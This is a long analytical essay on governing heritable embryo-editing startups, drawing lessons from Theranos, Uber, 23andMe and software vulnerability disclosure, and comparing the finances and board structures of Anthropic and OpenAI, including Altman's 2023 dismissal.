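The market could grow even without enhancement. A 2020 report by the US and British science academies suggested that there might be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa who are certain to pass on sickle cell disease, though few of them could pay much. Amato thinks that, if editing proves safe, it could also help older women who produce only a few embryos. But clinics would have to edit before they could tell which embryos carried the disorder, so healthy embryos would be exposed to the risk too. Rich backers may not need a profit. Armstrong and Altman could lose their stakes in Preventive with little effect on their wealth, which removes the pressure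 of running out of money but also makes it easier to carry on after more cautious investors would have stopped.

### The case for and against going ahead

Founders argue that editing early makes biological sense. Harrington told KTVU that an adult's disease may already affect hundreds of billions of cells, and that treatment usually cannot undo the damage. An embryo has a handful of cells, and the editor does not have to travel through the blood to reach them, so embryo editing would not require the large doses of virus that killed the boy in HuidaGene's trial.

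They also argue that research should go ahead so that the public can learn whether editing is safe. Federal money is unavailable, so the realistic choice in the US is between open and secret private research. Some scientists and investors quietly agree. The Center for Genetics and Society reprints a column in which Michelle Lynn Hall, a life-science investor, supports a "more liberal approach" and says curing a disease early is more humane.

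This is a good argument for laboratory research, and many opponents of gene-edited babies accept it. Knoepfler (2026) wants a temporary moratorium on pregnancies but not on laboratory work (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*). But the startups have been open mainly about their ambitions. Manhattan Genomics hid its investors, and Preventive turned down interviews with KQED and Undark. Openness would help patients more if the companies published every failed experiment, as Egli's laboratory published its results on mosaic embryos.

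There is a sharper dispute over who decides when the method is safe. In 2020, an international commission set strict scientific criteria for heritable editing and said that countries unable to enforce all of them should not approve it. The commission found it "difficult to envision" a test that could confirm, before transfer, that every cell in an embryo carried the right edit. Preventive has promised to wait for research that shows the method is safe. Origin has promised to advance "only when safety thresholds are met", but its announcement gives no figures for those thresholds.

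A useful threshold would be numerical. Because nobody can fully test an embryo and then transfer it, researchers would have to take apart many similar embryos and infer how often editing goes wrong. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 had a serious fault, they would need to examine about 300 and find no serious faults. A company could publish such a target before it began and let outsiders check the results against it. Without one, it can decide after seeing the results that they are good enough.

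In May 2025 three organisations that represent people who make gene therapies, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two scientific societies, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They estimated that the safety research needed would take "much more than a decade". Bruce Levine, a former president of the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, one of the three, said that scientists "simply lack the tools to make it safe now", according to Gizmodo's *When will genetically modifying our children go mainstream*.

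Berry, by contrast, told the Berkeley audience that a well-funded team could probably transfer edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Amato said in June 2025 that she thought the technology was three to five years from being ready. She also sees "some naiveté" among people in these companies about how hard it would be to do this properly.

In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the case for waiting at least ten years, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unsettled questions of ethics and governance. The safety objection could weaken as gene editors improve, but few couples would need even a perfectly safe editor.

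Fyodor Urnov of the Innovative Genomics Institute told KQED, with "zero joy and one hundred percent dread", that making an edited baby is scientifically feasible. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene, an embryo has a one-in-four chance of inheriting the disease. With four embryos, the chance that all are affected is 1 in 256, so most couples can choose one without the disease. For people already born with a disease, Urnov points to treatments like KJ Muldoon's.

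Urnov develops such treatments, so he has a professional interest in them. The arithmetic is sound for carriers, though it leaves out embryos that never lead to a pregnancy. It also does not apply to couples whose embryos are all affected, who must choose between editing, donor eggs or sperm, adoption and accepting the disease. The disagreement is about whether a dozen such births a year justify exposing a child and their descendants to unknown risks.

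### Ways round the rule

Companies have discussed two ways to reach patients without the FDA, one of which is to work abroad. Preventive has considered the United Arab Emirates, where Long said embryo editing is legal. But the Guardian (2026) wrote that no country allows heritable editing and that 70 have laws against it. Both could be true if the Emirates has no rule against editing embryos in a laboratory but has never approved a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

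Bootstrap's founder, Chase Denecke, talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras with light regulation. Biopolitical Times relayed a report that the company hoped to start trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. The zone's legal status is uncertain because the Honduran Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the law behind it was unconstitutional.

Mitochondrial replacement, which the budget clause also blocks, has already been done abroad. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy from an embryo made this way, which he had transferred in Mexico. The FDA wrote to Zhang the next year that exporting the embryo from the US had also been illegal, and told him to stop marketing the technique. A company could avoid the objection to exporting embryos by fertilising and editing the eggs abroad. According to the Center for Genetics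 and Society's *Strict new guidelines lay out a path to heritable human gene editing*, a *STAT* investigation in November 2026 found that clinics now offer mitochondrial replacement routinely, although the US still prohibits it.

This precedent should worry anyone who relies on the budget clause. American parents could travel for an edited embryo and come home pregnant, and no American regulator would be responsible for monitoring the child. If a problem appeared ten years later, doctors might not know the child had been edited unless the parents told them.

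The second route is through state law. Tie has pointed to the "Right to Try" laws of several states, which let patients use treatments the FDA has not approved, and Origin says it has an adviser who helped change such rules. But these laws are a poor fit for embryo editing. The federal version, passed in 2018, covers patients with life-threatening illnesses, and the drugs must have finished a phase 1 trial and still be under FDA investigation. Montana went further in 2025 by licensing clinics to sell experimental treatments, but it also requires a completed phase 1 trial. An embryo-editing company cannot run that trial in the US, because the FDA cannot accept its application.

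A state could pass a law specifically for embryo editing, but federal drug law would still apply, so a clinic there would be betting that the FDA would not enforce it. That bet might be reasonable, because the FDA let Theranos keep testing patients while telling the company it needed clearance.

### Whether anyone has been stopped

Some of the conditions that helped Theranos last so long are present here: rich investors from outside the field, unpublished science and a founder whom nobody could remove. Altman and Armstrong made their careers in software and cryptocurrency, while the gene-editing industry's trade body wants a moratorium. Private companies do not have to publish their experiments. Nobody outside Preventive knows how its votes are divided. Its expert advisers are better qualified than most of Theranos's directors but have no obvious power to overrule its managers.

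Removing a founder would also achieve less than it would have at Theranos. Manhattan Genomics closed, and within three months Tie had another company with a similar purpose. An embryo-editing startup needs a laboratory, a few specialists and donated eggs, so a founder with willing backers can start another quickly.

The largest difference is that these companies have no patients. There is no evidence that any of them has misled customers, placed an edited embryo in a womb or lied to investors. The lack of FDA oversight has not yet led to trouble among the American startups, though He Jiankui's experiment is a clear example of such trouble elsewhere.

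Bootstrap stopped because it could not raise funds and Manhattan Genomics stopped because of a quarrel, so neither case is evidence that investors screen for safety. Bootstrap may have failed to raise funds because investors disliked its plans, or because biotech funding was scarce. The press had more effect than investors, since the *Wall Street Journal*'s report led Preventive to say publicly that it would not attempt a pregnancy before the research was done. Outsiders can now hold the company to that statement. The call for a moratorium has no legal force, and the companies it most concerned had not signed it.

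The budget clause is the only barrier that clearly binds these startups, and it applies only in the US and only until Congress drops it. Manhattan Genomics was lobbying to change it. Patents may be another barrier. The Broad Institute, the research centre in Massachusetts that licenses base and prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use to modify the human germline. Universities can do internal research without a licence, but a company that sold edited embryos would need one wherever the institute holds patents. To enforce those patents, the institute would have to be willing to sue.

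## What the software industry's record teaches

Some of the richest backers of embryo editing made their money in software and cryptocurrency, where companies often release a product early and fix it later. This is sensible for most software, because most faults only waste users' time and annoy them, and long testing delays useful features while still missing faults that appear only on customers' machines. Until the 1990s, companies sold programs on disks, and correcting a serious fault could mean mailing a new disk to every customer. Now a company can send a corrected version to millions of people over the internet in hours, at almost no cost per copy. Many programs also send crash reports automatically, so engineers learn about faults quickly.

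Suppose a company sends a new version of a program to 1% of its 10 million users, and a fault crashes it for one user in 1,000. About 100 crash reports arrive on the first day, and the engineers withdraw the version before the other 9.9 million users receive it. Now suppose a gene-editing treatment causes cancer in one patient in 100, ten years after the infusion, and the company treats 500 patients a year. About 5,000 people will have received it before the first tumours appear. About 50 of them will develop cancer, and none can have the edit reversed.

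Releasing early therefore works when harm becomes apparent before many people have the product, and when the fix reaches those who already have it. Software does not always meet those conditions. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many of them could not run long enough to receive the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

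### From Facebook to biology

"Move fast and break things" was an internal motto at Facebook. In a 2012 letter to investors, published when the company listed its shares, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. Facebook dropped the motto two years later in favour of moving fast with stable infrastructure. Zuckerberg said that stopping to fix faults had been slowing the company down.

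The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz has promoted the idea that biology is becoming more like software. In *16 Bio Myths and Misconceptions*, Conde (2020), a partner at the firm, argues that a failed conventional drug leaves little for the next project to use, whereas engineered treatments improve "like versions of software". Once a company can deliver one gene to one type of cell, it can deliver another more easily. Conde also says a company can tinker with a CRISPR system until it performs well, and may need only small trials if the cures are dramatic.

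Conde is right about reuse. The FDA relies on the same idea in its plan to let results from several custom-made treatments support approval of the underlying method, and Verve produced something like a second version when it put its editor in a different nanoparticle. But the second version went to new patients and could not help the person whose liver had reacted to the first. A new guide RNA also brings its own off-target sites, and even dramatic cures in a small trial provide little evidence about rare injuries.

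Conde calls it a strawman to object that "move fast and break things" does not suit health care, because Silicon Valley also builds satellites and rockets. The rocket example supports a more limited claim, since rocket companies can blow up prototypes when nobody is aboard but take more care with a crew. A gene-editing company can likewise fail often in cells and animals, then slow down before the first patient. Conde seems to accept this, writing that "all bets are off" once something enters the human body.

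### Uber and its founder

Uber, the ride-hailing company, applied the software approach to a business that cities regulated. It began offering rides in many places without taxi licences, arguing that it was a technology company, and regulators often changed their rules once enough people were using it. In 2016 the shareholders let Travis Kalanick, a co-founder who had run the company since 2010, fill three extra board seats.

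Early in 2017 a former Uber engineer described how managers had ignored sexual harassment, and the *New York Times* revealed that the company had used a program called Greyball to show false information to officials who were trying to catch its drivers. That June five large investors demanded that Kalanick resign as chief executive, and he did. He kept his board seat, and in September he appointed two more directors without consulting the rest of the board.

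Kalanick had a weaker hold on Uber than Elizabeth Holmes had on Theranos. In a lawsuit that August, the venture firm Benchmark put his holding at about 10% of the shares and 16% of the votes. He therefore needed allies to win a vote, which probably made it easier to push him out. Even so, Benchmark had had a partner on Uber's board for years and moved against him only once the scandals were public. In October the board agreed to give every share one vote, as part of a deal that brought in the Japanese investor SoftBank.

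### A death in Arizona

Uber was also developing self-driving cars, and in December 2016 it began testing them in San Francisco without the permit California required. The state cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, which had no process for checking that such tests were safe. On 18 March 2018, nine months after Kalanick resigned, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night.

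The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It recognised that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake hard because Uber had designed it to leave emergencies to the human operator if braking could no longer prevent a collision. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

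The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The other factors it cited were Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Uber had set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The company rarely checked the videos of its operators, but its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators using phones against the rules.

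Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record how the software behaved. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew to one, and told investigators that this had allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) noted that the change came less than five months before the crash, and that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two. Uber gave up a safeguard to collect data faster, which is what critics of venture capital fear. But a shortage of money does not explain the decision, because Uber had billions of dollars in the bank. Founder control does not explain it well either, since Kalanick had already resigned as chief executive.

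Uber then fixed the system much as a software company would. It put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's braking switched on, created a safety department and limited its tests to 25 miles an hour. When engineers simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. The changes may protect other pedestrians, but Herzberg, unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, had never agreed to take part in a test.

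Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB recommended that states examine a company's safety plan before letting it test on public roads, a step similar to the FDA's review before a first trial.

### Hiding a theft as research

Uber also hid a failure it had already had a chance to fix. According to McKeown (2025), in *USA v. Sullivan*, a hacker broke into the company's data in 2014 with a login key from publicly visible code. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, began investigating. In October 2016 other hackers found the same kind of key in Uber's private code and downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate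 court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had prosecuted computer crime for the federal government and had recently testified to the FTC about how Uber protected its data. He and his staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. Sullivan told Kalanick that the hackers had signed the agreement, but he did not tell Uber's chief lawyer, and nobody told the FTC.

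Sullivan at first falsely told Dara Khosrowshahi, whom the board had hired to replace Kalanick, that the hackers had not downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi learned the truth in the autumn of 2017, dismissed Sullivan and announced the breach, more than a year after it happened. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation in 2023. The appeals court upheld the conviction, rejecting the argument that Uber could make the break-in lawful afterwards by signing a contract with the hackers. In November 2025 the court refused to rehear the case, and Sullivan appealed to the Supreme Court in March 2026.

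The episode is some of the better evidence against founder control. The company stayed silent while the founder was in charge, and his successor disclosed the breach. Still, a new chief executive can blame old problems on the last one, so Khosrowshahi had less to lose by being open. Similarly, Guenzel and Liu found that drug-development executives who had run a project from the start were more reluctant to abandon it. So a change of leadership may help disclosure whether or not the departing executive had special voting rights.

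Sullivan's expertise did not help either. He understood the breach far better than Theranos's directors understood blood tests, but he used that knowledge to hide it.

### 23andMe between the two industries

The Californian company 23andMe sold a genetic test as though it were an internet service. Customers mailed in a tube of saliva, the company read selected points in their DNA, and the customers saw their results on a website. Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder and the chief executive, was married to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, and Google was an early investor. The company raised about $240 million in five rounds between 2007 and 2015. In 2015 investors valued it at more than $1 billion, although it had yet to make a profit.

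23andMe described its reports as information that belonged to the customer, not as medical tests, and treated the service as something to improve in response to customers and critics. That works for a website's layout, but a woman wrongly told that she carries a BRCA mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast cancer may have surgery before the error is corrected. A woman wrongly told that she doesn't carry one may skip the scans that would have caught a tumour.

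In November 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop selling its health reports until it had approval. The agency said it had held more than 14 meetings and calls with the company, which had not contacted it since May. Its letter described possible harms but cited no customers whom the tests had already hurt. 23andMe kept selling ancestry reports and, under pressure from the FDA, began submitting evidence that it had not gathered on its own initiative. In 2015 the FDA allowed a test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, and in 2017 it allowed reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease. A limited BRCA test followed in 2018.

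If 23andMe had been a listed company in 2013, its shares would probably have plunged and Wojcicki would have come under pressure to resign. But it was private, and its investors seem to have applied little such pressure. They put in another $115 million in 2015, less than two years after the order.

Wojcicki was still hard to challenge after 23andMe went public in 2021, because her shares carried extra votes and gave her about 49% of the total. In September 2024 all seven independent directors, unable to change the company's course, resigned together after disagreeing with her over its future. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a nonprofit that Wojcicki controls bought most of it that summer for $305 million.

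The main causes of the bankruptcy were commercial. Most customers needed only one test, and the company had spent heavily on developing drugs. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence about safety, but it shows what can happen to obligations that outlast a company. Hackers had already obtained information about 6.9 million customers in 2023, and people can't change their DNA as they would a stolen password. When the company failed, a court could sell the genetic data of its remaining customers. If a gene-editing company failed, its patients would similarly depend on whoever took over their records and follow-up.

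### Telling the maker first

A better lesson comes from how researchers report software security flaws. In the 1990s, many researchers published flaws as soon as they found them, complaining that companies ignored private warnings. This forced companies to fix the flaws but also showed criminals how to exploit them. Most of the industry has since adopted coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company privately, the company prepares a fix, and the two publish on an agreed date. If the company stalls, the researcher can publish anyway. Google's security team, for instance, normally allows 90 days. A public catalogue gives each flaw a number so everyone can tell which one a warning concerns.

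In October 2026, two flaws became public in the programming language PHP that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose language is known. The PHP Foundation admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a fault found by an outside audit. Nobody could show how to exploit it at the time, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's add-on programs. The volunteers and staff responsible made decisions by consensus, could not agree, and let the work stall for months. The foundation calls this a "structural failure".

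On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, working in a programme run by OpenAI, showed that an attack was possible. The PHP team and its partners spent the next two months preparing a fix and passing it privately to large hosting companies, planning to publish it on 22 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes the early disclosures that followed. The flaws' catalogue numbers appeared on a public forum two days early, so the team moved the release a day earlier. Calif accidentally posted a video of the attack. Chainguard, a software distributor, published the corrected version more than six hours early, which let anyone find the flaw by comparing it with the old version.

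*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October while their owners installed the fix. The EU's computer emergency team had advised disconnecting any server that could not be patched immediately. Disconnecting a server suspends the risk until the fix is installed, but a patient with an edited liver does not have that option.

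Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judges that coordinated disclosure worked, because the biggest hosts had the fix early and no wave of mass break-ins followed. Luck also helped, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, days before the patches, so somebody had either found the flaws independently or learned of them from the group. Many smaller sites stayed exposed for longer because PHP fixes reach servers more slowly than browser updates reach users. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that a third flaw became public two days after the release without any such preparation, and that PHP was still working on a fix in mid-November, which gave attackers nearly four weeks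 to study the flaw.

PHP has no venture investors or founder with special votes, yet its maintainers left a warning unresolved for almost two years. They blame their decision-making and a shortage of skilled people, much as James Wilson blamed understaffing for some of the failures in Pennsylvania. Their workload has since grown, and between July and mid-October 2026 they published 15 flaws and examined more than 100 reports that turned out to be wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

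### An equivalent for off-target edits

Suppose a university laboratory discovers that the guide RNA in a current trial also directs Cas9 to a tumour-suppressor gene in people with a common genetic variant. If the laboratory tells the company running the trial, the company may have to inform the FDA and its trial doctors, but it does not have to tell a rival whose guide RNA is almost identical. A system like the one for software would have to get the warning to the rival too.

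Outside researchers would first need access. Anyone can download PHP and attack their own copy, but outsiders cannot buy a gene editor and rarely see patients' cells, so companies would have to publish the guide RNA's sequence, the type of editor, the sites they checked and the methods they used. Outside scientists found the extra site for exa-cel because they could examine its guide RNA. Patents already protect many of these sequences from the imitators companies may worry about.

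The private period could be shorter than in software. Security researchers keep a flaw quiet because criminals could use it, but nobody can attack a patient through an off-target site. The period would only need to give another laboratory time to repeat the finding and doctors time to call their patients before the news breaks. The mistaken alarm about CRISPR in 2017 showed why findings should be repeated. A month would often be enough to repeat a test on edited cells.

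Somebody would have to receive the reports and pass them on. The FDA is a poor choice under present rules, because it must keep trial files confidential. The software industry has long relied on a neutral centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate warnings that affect several companies. A similar centre for gene editing could keep a public catalogue of findings, with the guide RNA, editor, cell type, site and frequency of each. Each entry should also list what the test could not detect, such as large deletions. PHP's experience suggests that the centre would need paid staff to sort real findings from mistakes.

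Repair is the hardest part of the software industry's practice to copy. For future patients, a company can redesign the guide RNA or screen for the variant. For patients it has already treated, it can only offer closer monitoring, such as regular blood tests for an edited cell that is multiplying too fast. Monitoring requires an up-to-date list of patients and money that will still be available if the company closes.

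Companies would also need a reason to take part. Software makers cooperate largely because anyone who finds a flaw can publish it without them. Outsiders can seldom threaten to do the same to a gene-editing company, because it holds most of the evidence about its own product. A company that disclosed problems would also look riskier to investors than a rival that didn't. If the FDA, leading journals or a group of specialist funds required every company to take part, that disadvantage would disappear. The requirement should also bar payments for silence, since Uber hid a data theft by paying the hackers through a programme meant to reward people who report flaws.

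### Three industries compared

A gene-editing company has fewer ways to correct a mistake than a software company and faces far stricter review before it can sell anything. Diagnostic companies fall between the two, and the rules for their tests depend partly on where the testing takes place.

| | Software | Diagnostics | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | An update usually removes the fault, but cannot recover stolen data or undo an injury | A laboratory can correct a result, but not surgery or a missed treatment that followed from it | Doctors can treat the consequences but cannot withdraw the edit |
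| Who bears the harm | Users, and sometimes bystanders such as Herzberg | Patients who act on a wrong result | Patients, and descendants if the edit is heritable |
| Time until harm shows | Minutes for a crash; years for a hidden security flaw | Days if a second test contradicts the first; years if a disease goes undetected | Days or weeks for an immune reaction or liver injury; possibly a decade or more for cancer |
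| Approval before sale | None for most products; required for some uses, such as medical devices | FDA review for most kits sold to laboratories and for health-risk tests sold to the public; usually none for a test that one laboratory designs and runs itself | FDA permission before the first trial patient, and approval before sale |
| Duty to report | US states require companies to tell people about stolen personal data; since September 2026 EU law has required makers to report flaws that attackers are using | Makers of approved tests must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA; tests run within one laboratory largely escape this rule | Companies must report serious unexpected reactions in trials to the FDA within 7 or 15 days, but no law sets a similar deadline for telling the public |

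## How frontier AI developers compare

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, release products without a regulator's approval, as most software companies do, but like gene-editing companies they need outside funding for years. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, were started by founders who thought the technology could be catastrophic. Both companies set up unusual legal structures so that investors would not have final control. Those structures should help if money weakens safety, but some of them could increase the danger if it comes from a founder nobody can remove.

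### The size of the bills

Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public, which it did on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in any stock-market listing (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and the company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day (Bhuiyan 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). OpenAI has postponed its own listing, probably until 2027 (Barmann 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*). OpenAI's figures come from press accounts of what it told investors.

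| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Spending commitments | $895 billion, of which $70 billion falls due within a year | About $665 billion up to 2030 |

Anthropic's figures come from its updated prospectus of 2 November, as summarised in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mainly because of an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, which had become more valuable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the $895.4 billion excludes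 another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments for computing power.

The figure for OpenAI's loss comes from *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). It seems to be an adjusted figure, judging by *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), so the two companies' losses are not strictly comparable. The information on OpenAI's commitments comes from a Chinese business report, *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), which says that OpenAI cannot cancel them and does not expect to break even before 2029 or 2030. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

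Unlike Theranos, neither company is about to run out of money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. The pressure comes from its spending commitments. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70 billion due in the next 12 months, and its total commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. If OpenAI's commitments were spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, it would owe nearly $150 billion a year, almost four times its current annual revenue.

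A gene-editing company worried about a liver test can stop enrolling patients, lay off staff and wait, as many did after 2021. An AI developer that holds back a model for a month must still pay for its data centres, which cost Anthropic about $6 billion a month, although its older models keep earning money. Such commitments work much like debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw linked to more workplace injuries. The accounts don't show whether either company has shortened a safety test to meet these commitments.

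### What a public purpose requires

Both companies are Delaware public-benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of its prospectus, says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

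The law requires a balance but doesn't say where to strike it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says that the form "allows" directors to pursue all three aims at once, which better describes the law's practical effect. Delaware protects an informed director with no personal stake in a decision as long as some sensible person could have approved it. A board would very probably be safe from a lawsuit whether it read a worrying safety report and released the model anyway, citing the benefits to users, or held the model back and lost billions.

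Enforcement is also weak. Shareholders of a listed public-benefit corporation can sue over how it balances profit against its public benefit only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first closing price of $97, $2 million buys about 20,600 shares, so a determined campaigner could sue. But most shareholders have little reason to object when their company puts profit first, and neither a gene-editing company's patients nor people harmed by a model could sue under this law.

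Public-benefit status therefore mainly gives directors a defence when they want to be careful. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested the status might lead some investors to discount the stock, but the shares rose 17% on the first day.

### Anthropic's trust

Whether directors use that freedom depends on who appoints them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of the board. The trust can now elect and remove four of the seven directors through a special share that brings no money and no vote on other matters.

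The listing added a second special share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares Anthropic sells later, and gives its holder the power to fill the three remaining board seats. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with the arrangements that keep Zuckerberg and Musk in charge of their companies.

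Anthropic's founders have only some of what critics of Theranos mean by founder control. Elizabeth Holmes could choose every director, whereas Anthropic's founders can outvote all the other shareholders but choose only a minority of the board. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, explains that if a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

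But the trust is less independent and less powerful than its right to choose a majority of the board suggests. The founders helped select its first members. The agreement that governs it is not public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In early October the trust lacked a majority because one of its four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

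According to the prospectus, the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it probably has to act mainly through the directors it appoints, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. It is also unclear whether those directors would decide on a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule that such decisions go to the board. He also called the arrangement a "gamble of sorts" on the character of five people.

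The people overseeing Anthropic can be compared with Theranos's directors, who were eminent but knew little about blood tests. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which reprints a Reuters report, says the chair of Anthropic's trust, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Another trustee, Ben Bernanke, is an economist who used to head the US central bank. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads AI companies' documents closely, concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Still, Narasimhan knows what an outside safety review demands, because his company has to satisfy drug regulators. None of them is likely to be fooled as easily as Theranos's directors were, since outsiders can test Claude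 themselves.

On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's founders can overrule its trust if they have the employees on their side. Employees hold a class of shares that votes only on a few matters. Mowshowitz expects the trust to be in charge only after enough founders have left.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a business in 2019 to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public-benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation's safety committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

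On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than anything at Anthropic, because it specifies the decision that matters and who can reverse it. But under OpenAI's own safety rules, an internal group assesses a new model, and the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides whether it is safe enough to release. To stop a release they had approved, the committee would have to overrule that decision.

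Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". For this reason, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

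OpenAI's foundation has a financial interest in the share price. Its stake would be worth $260 billion at the $1 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in June, and a decision to halt an important model could cost it billions that it might have given to charity. Anthropic's trust has no comparable stake.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's old board had tested such a structure in November 2023. At the time, the nonprofit's directors fully controlled the business and owed no duty to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. Sam Altman, the chief executive, who has also invested in Preventive, had no shares with extra votes and could not legally stop the board from dismissing him.

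| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Four of the six directors dismiss Altman, saying he was not "consistently candid" with them. They also remove Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigns from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, takes over for the time being |
| 18 November | Investors and senior staff press the directors to bring Altman back |
| 19 November | Talks fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive |
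| 20 November | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns. One of them is Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal |
| 21 November | OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board. Only one of the directors who dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stays |
| March 2024 | An outside law firm's review finds that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, led to the dismissal. Altman rejoins the board |

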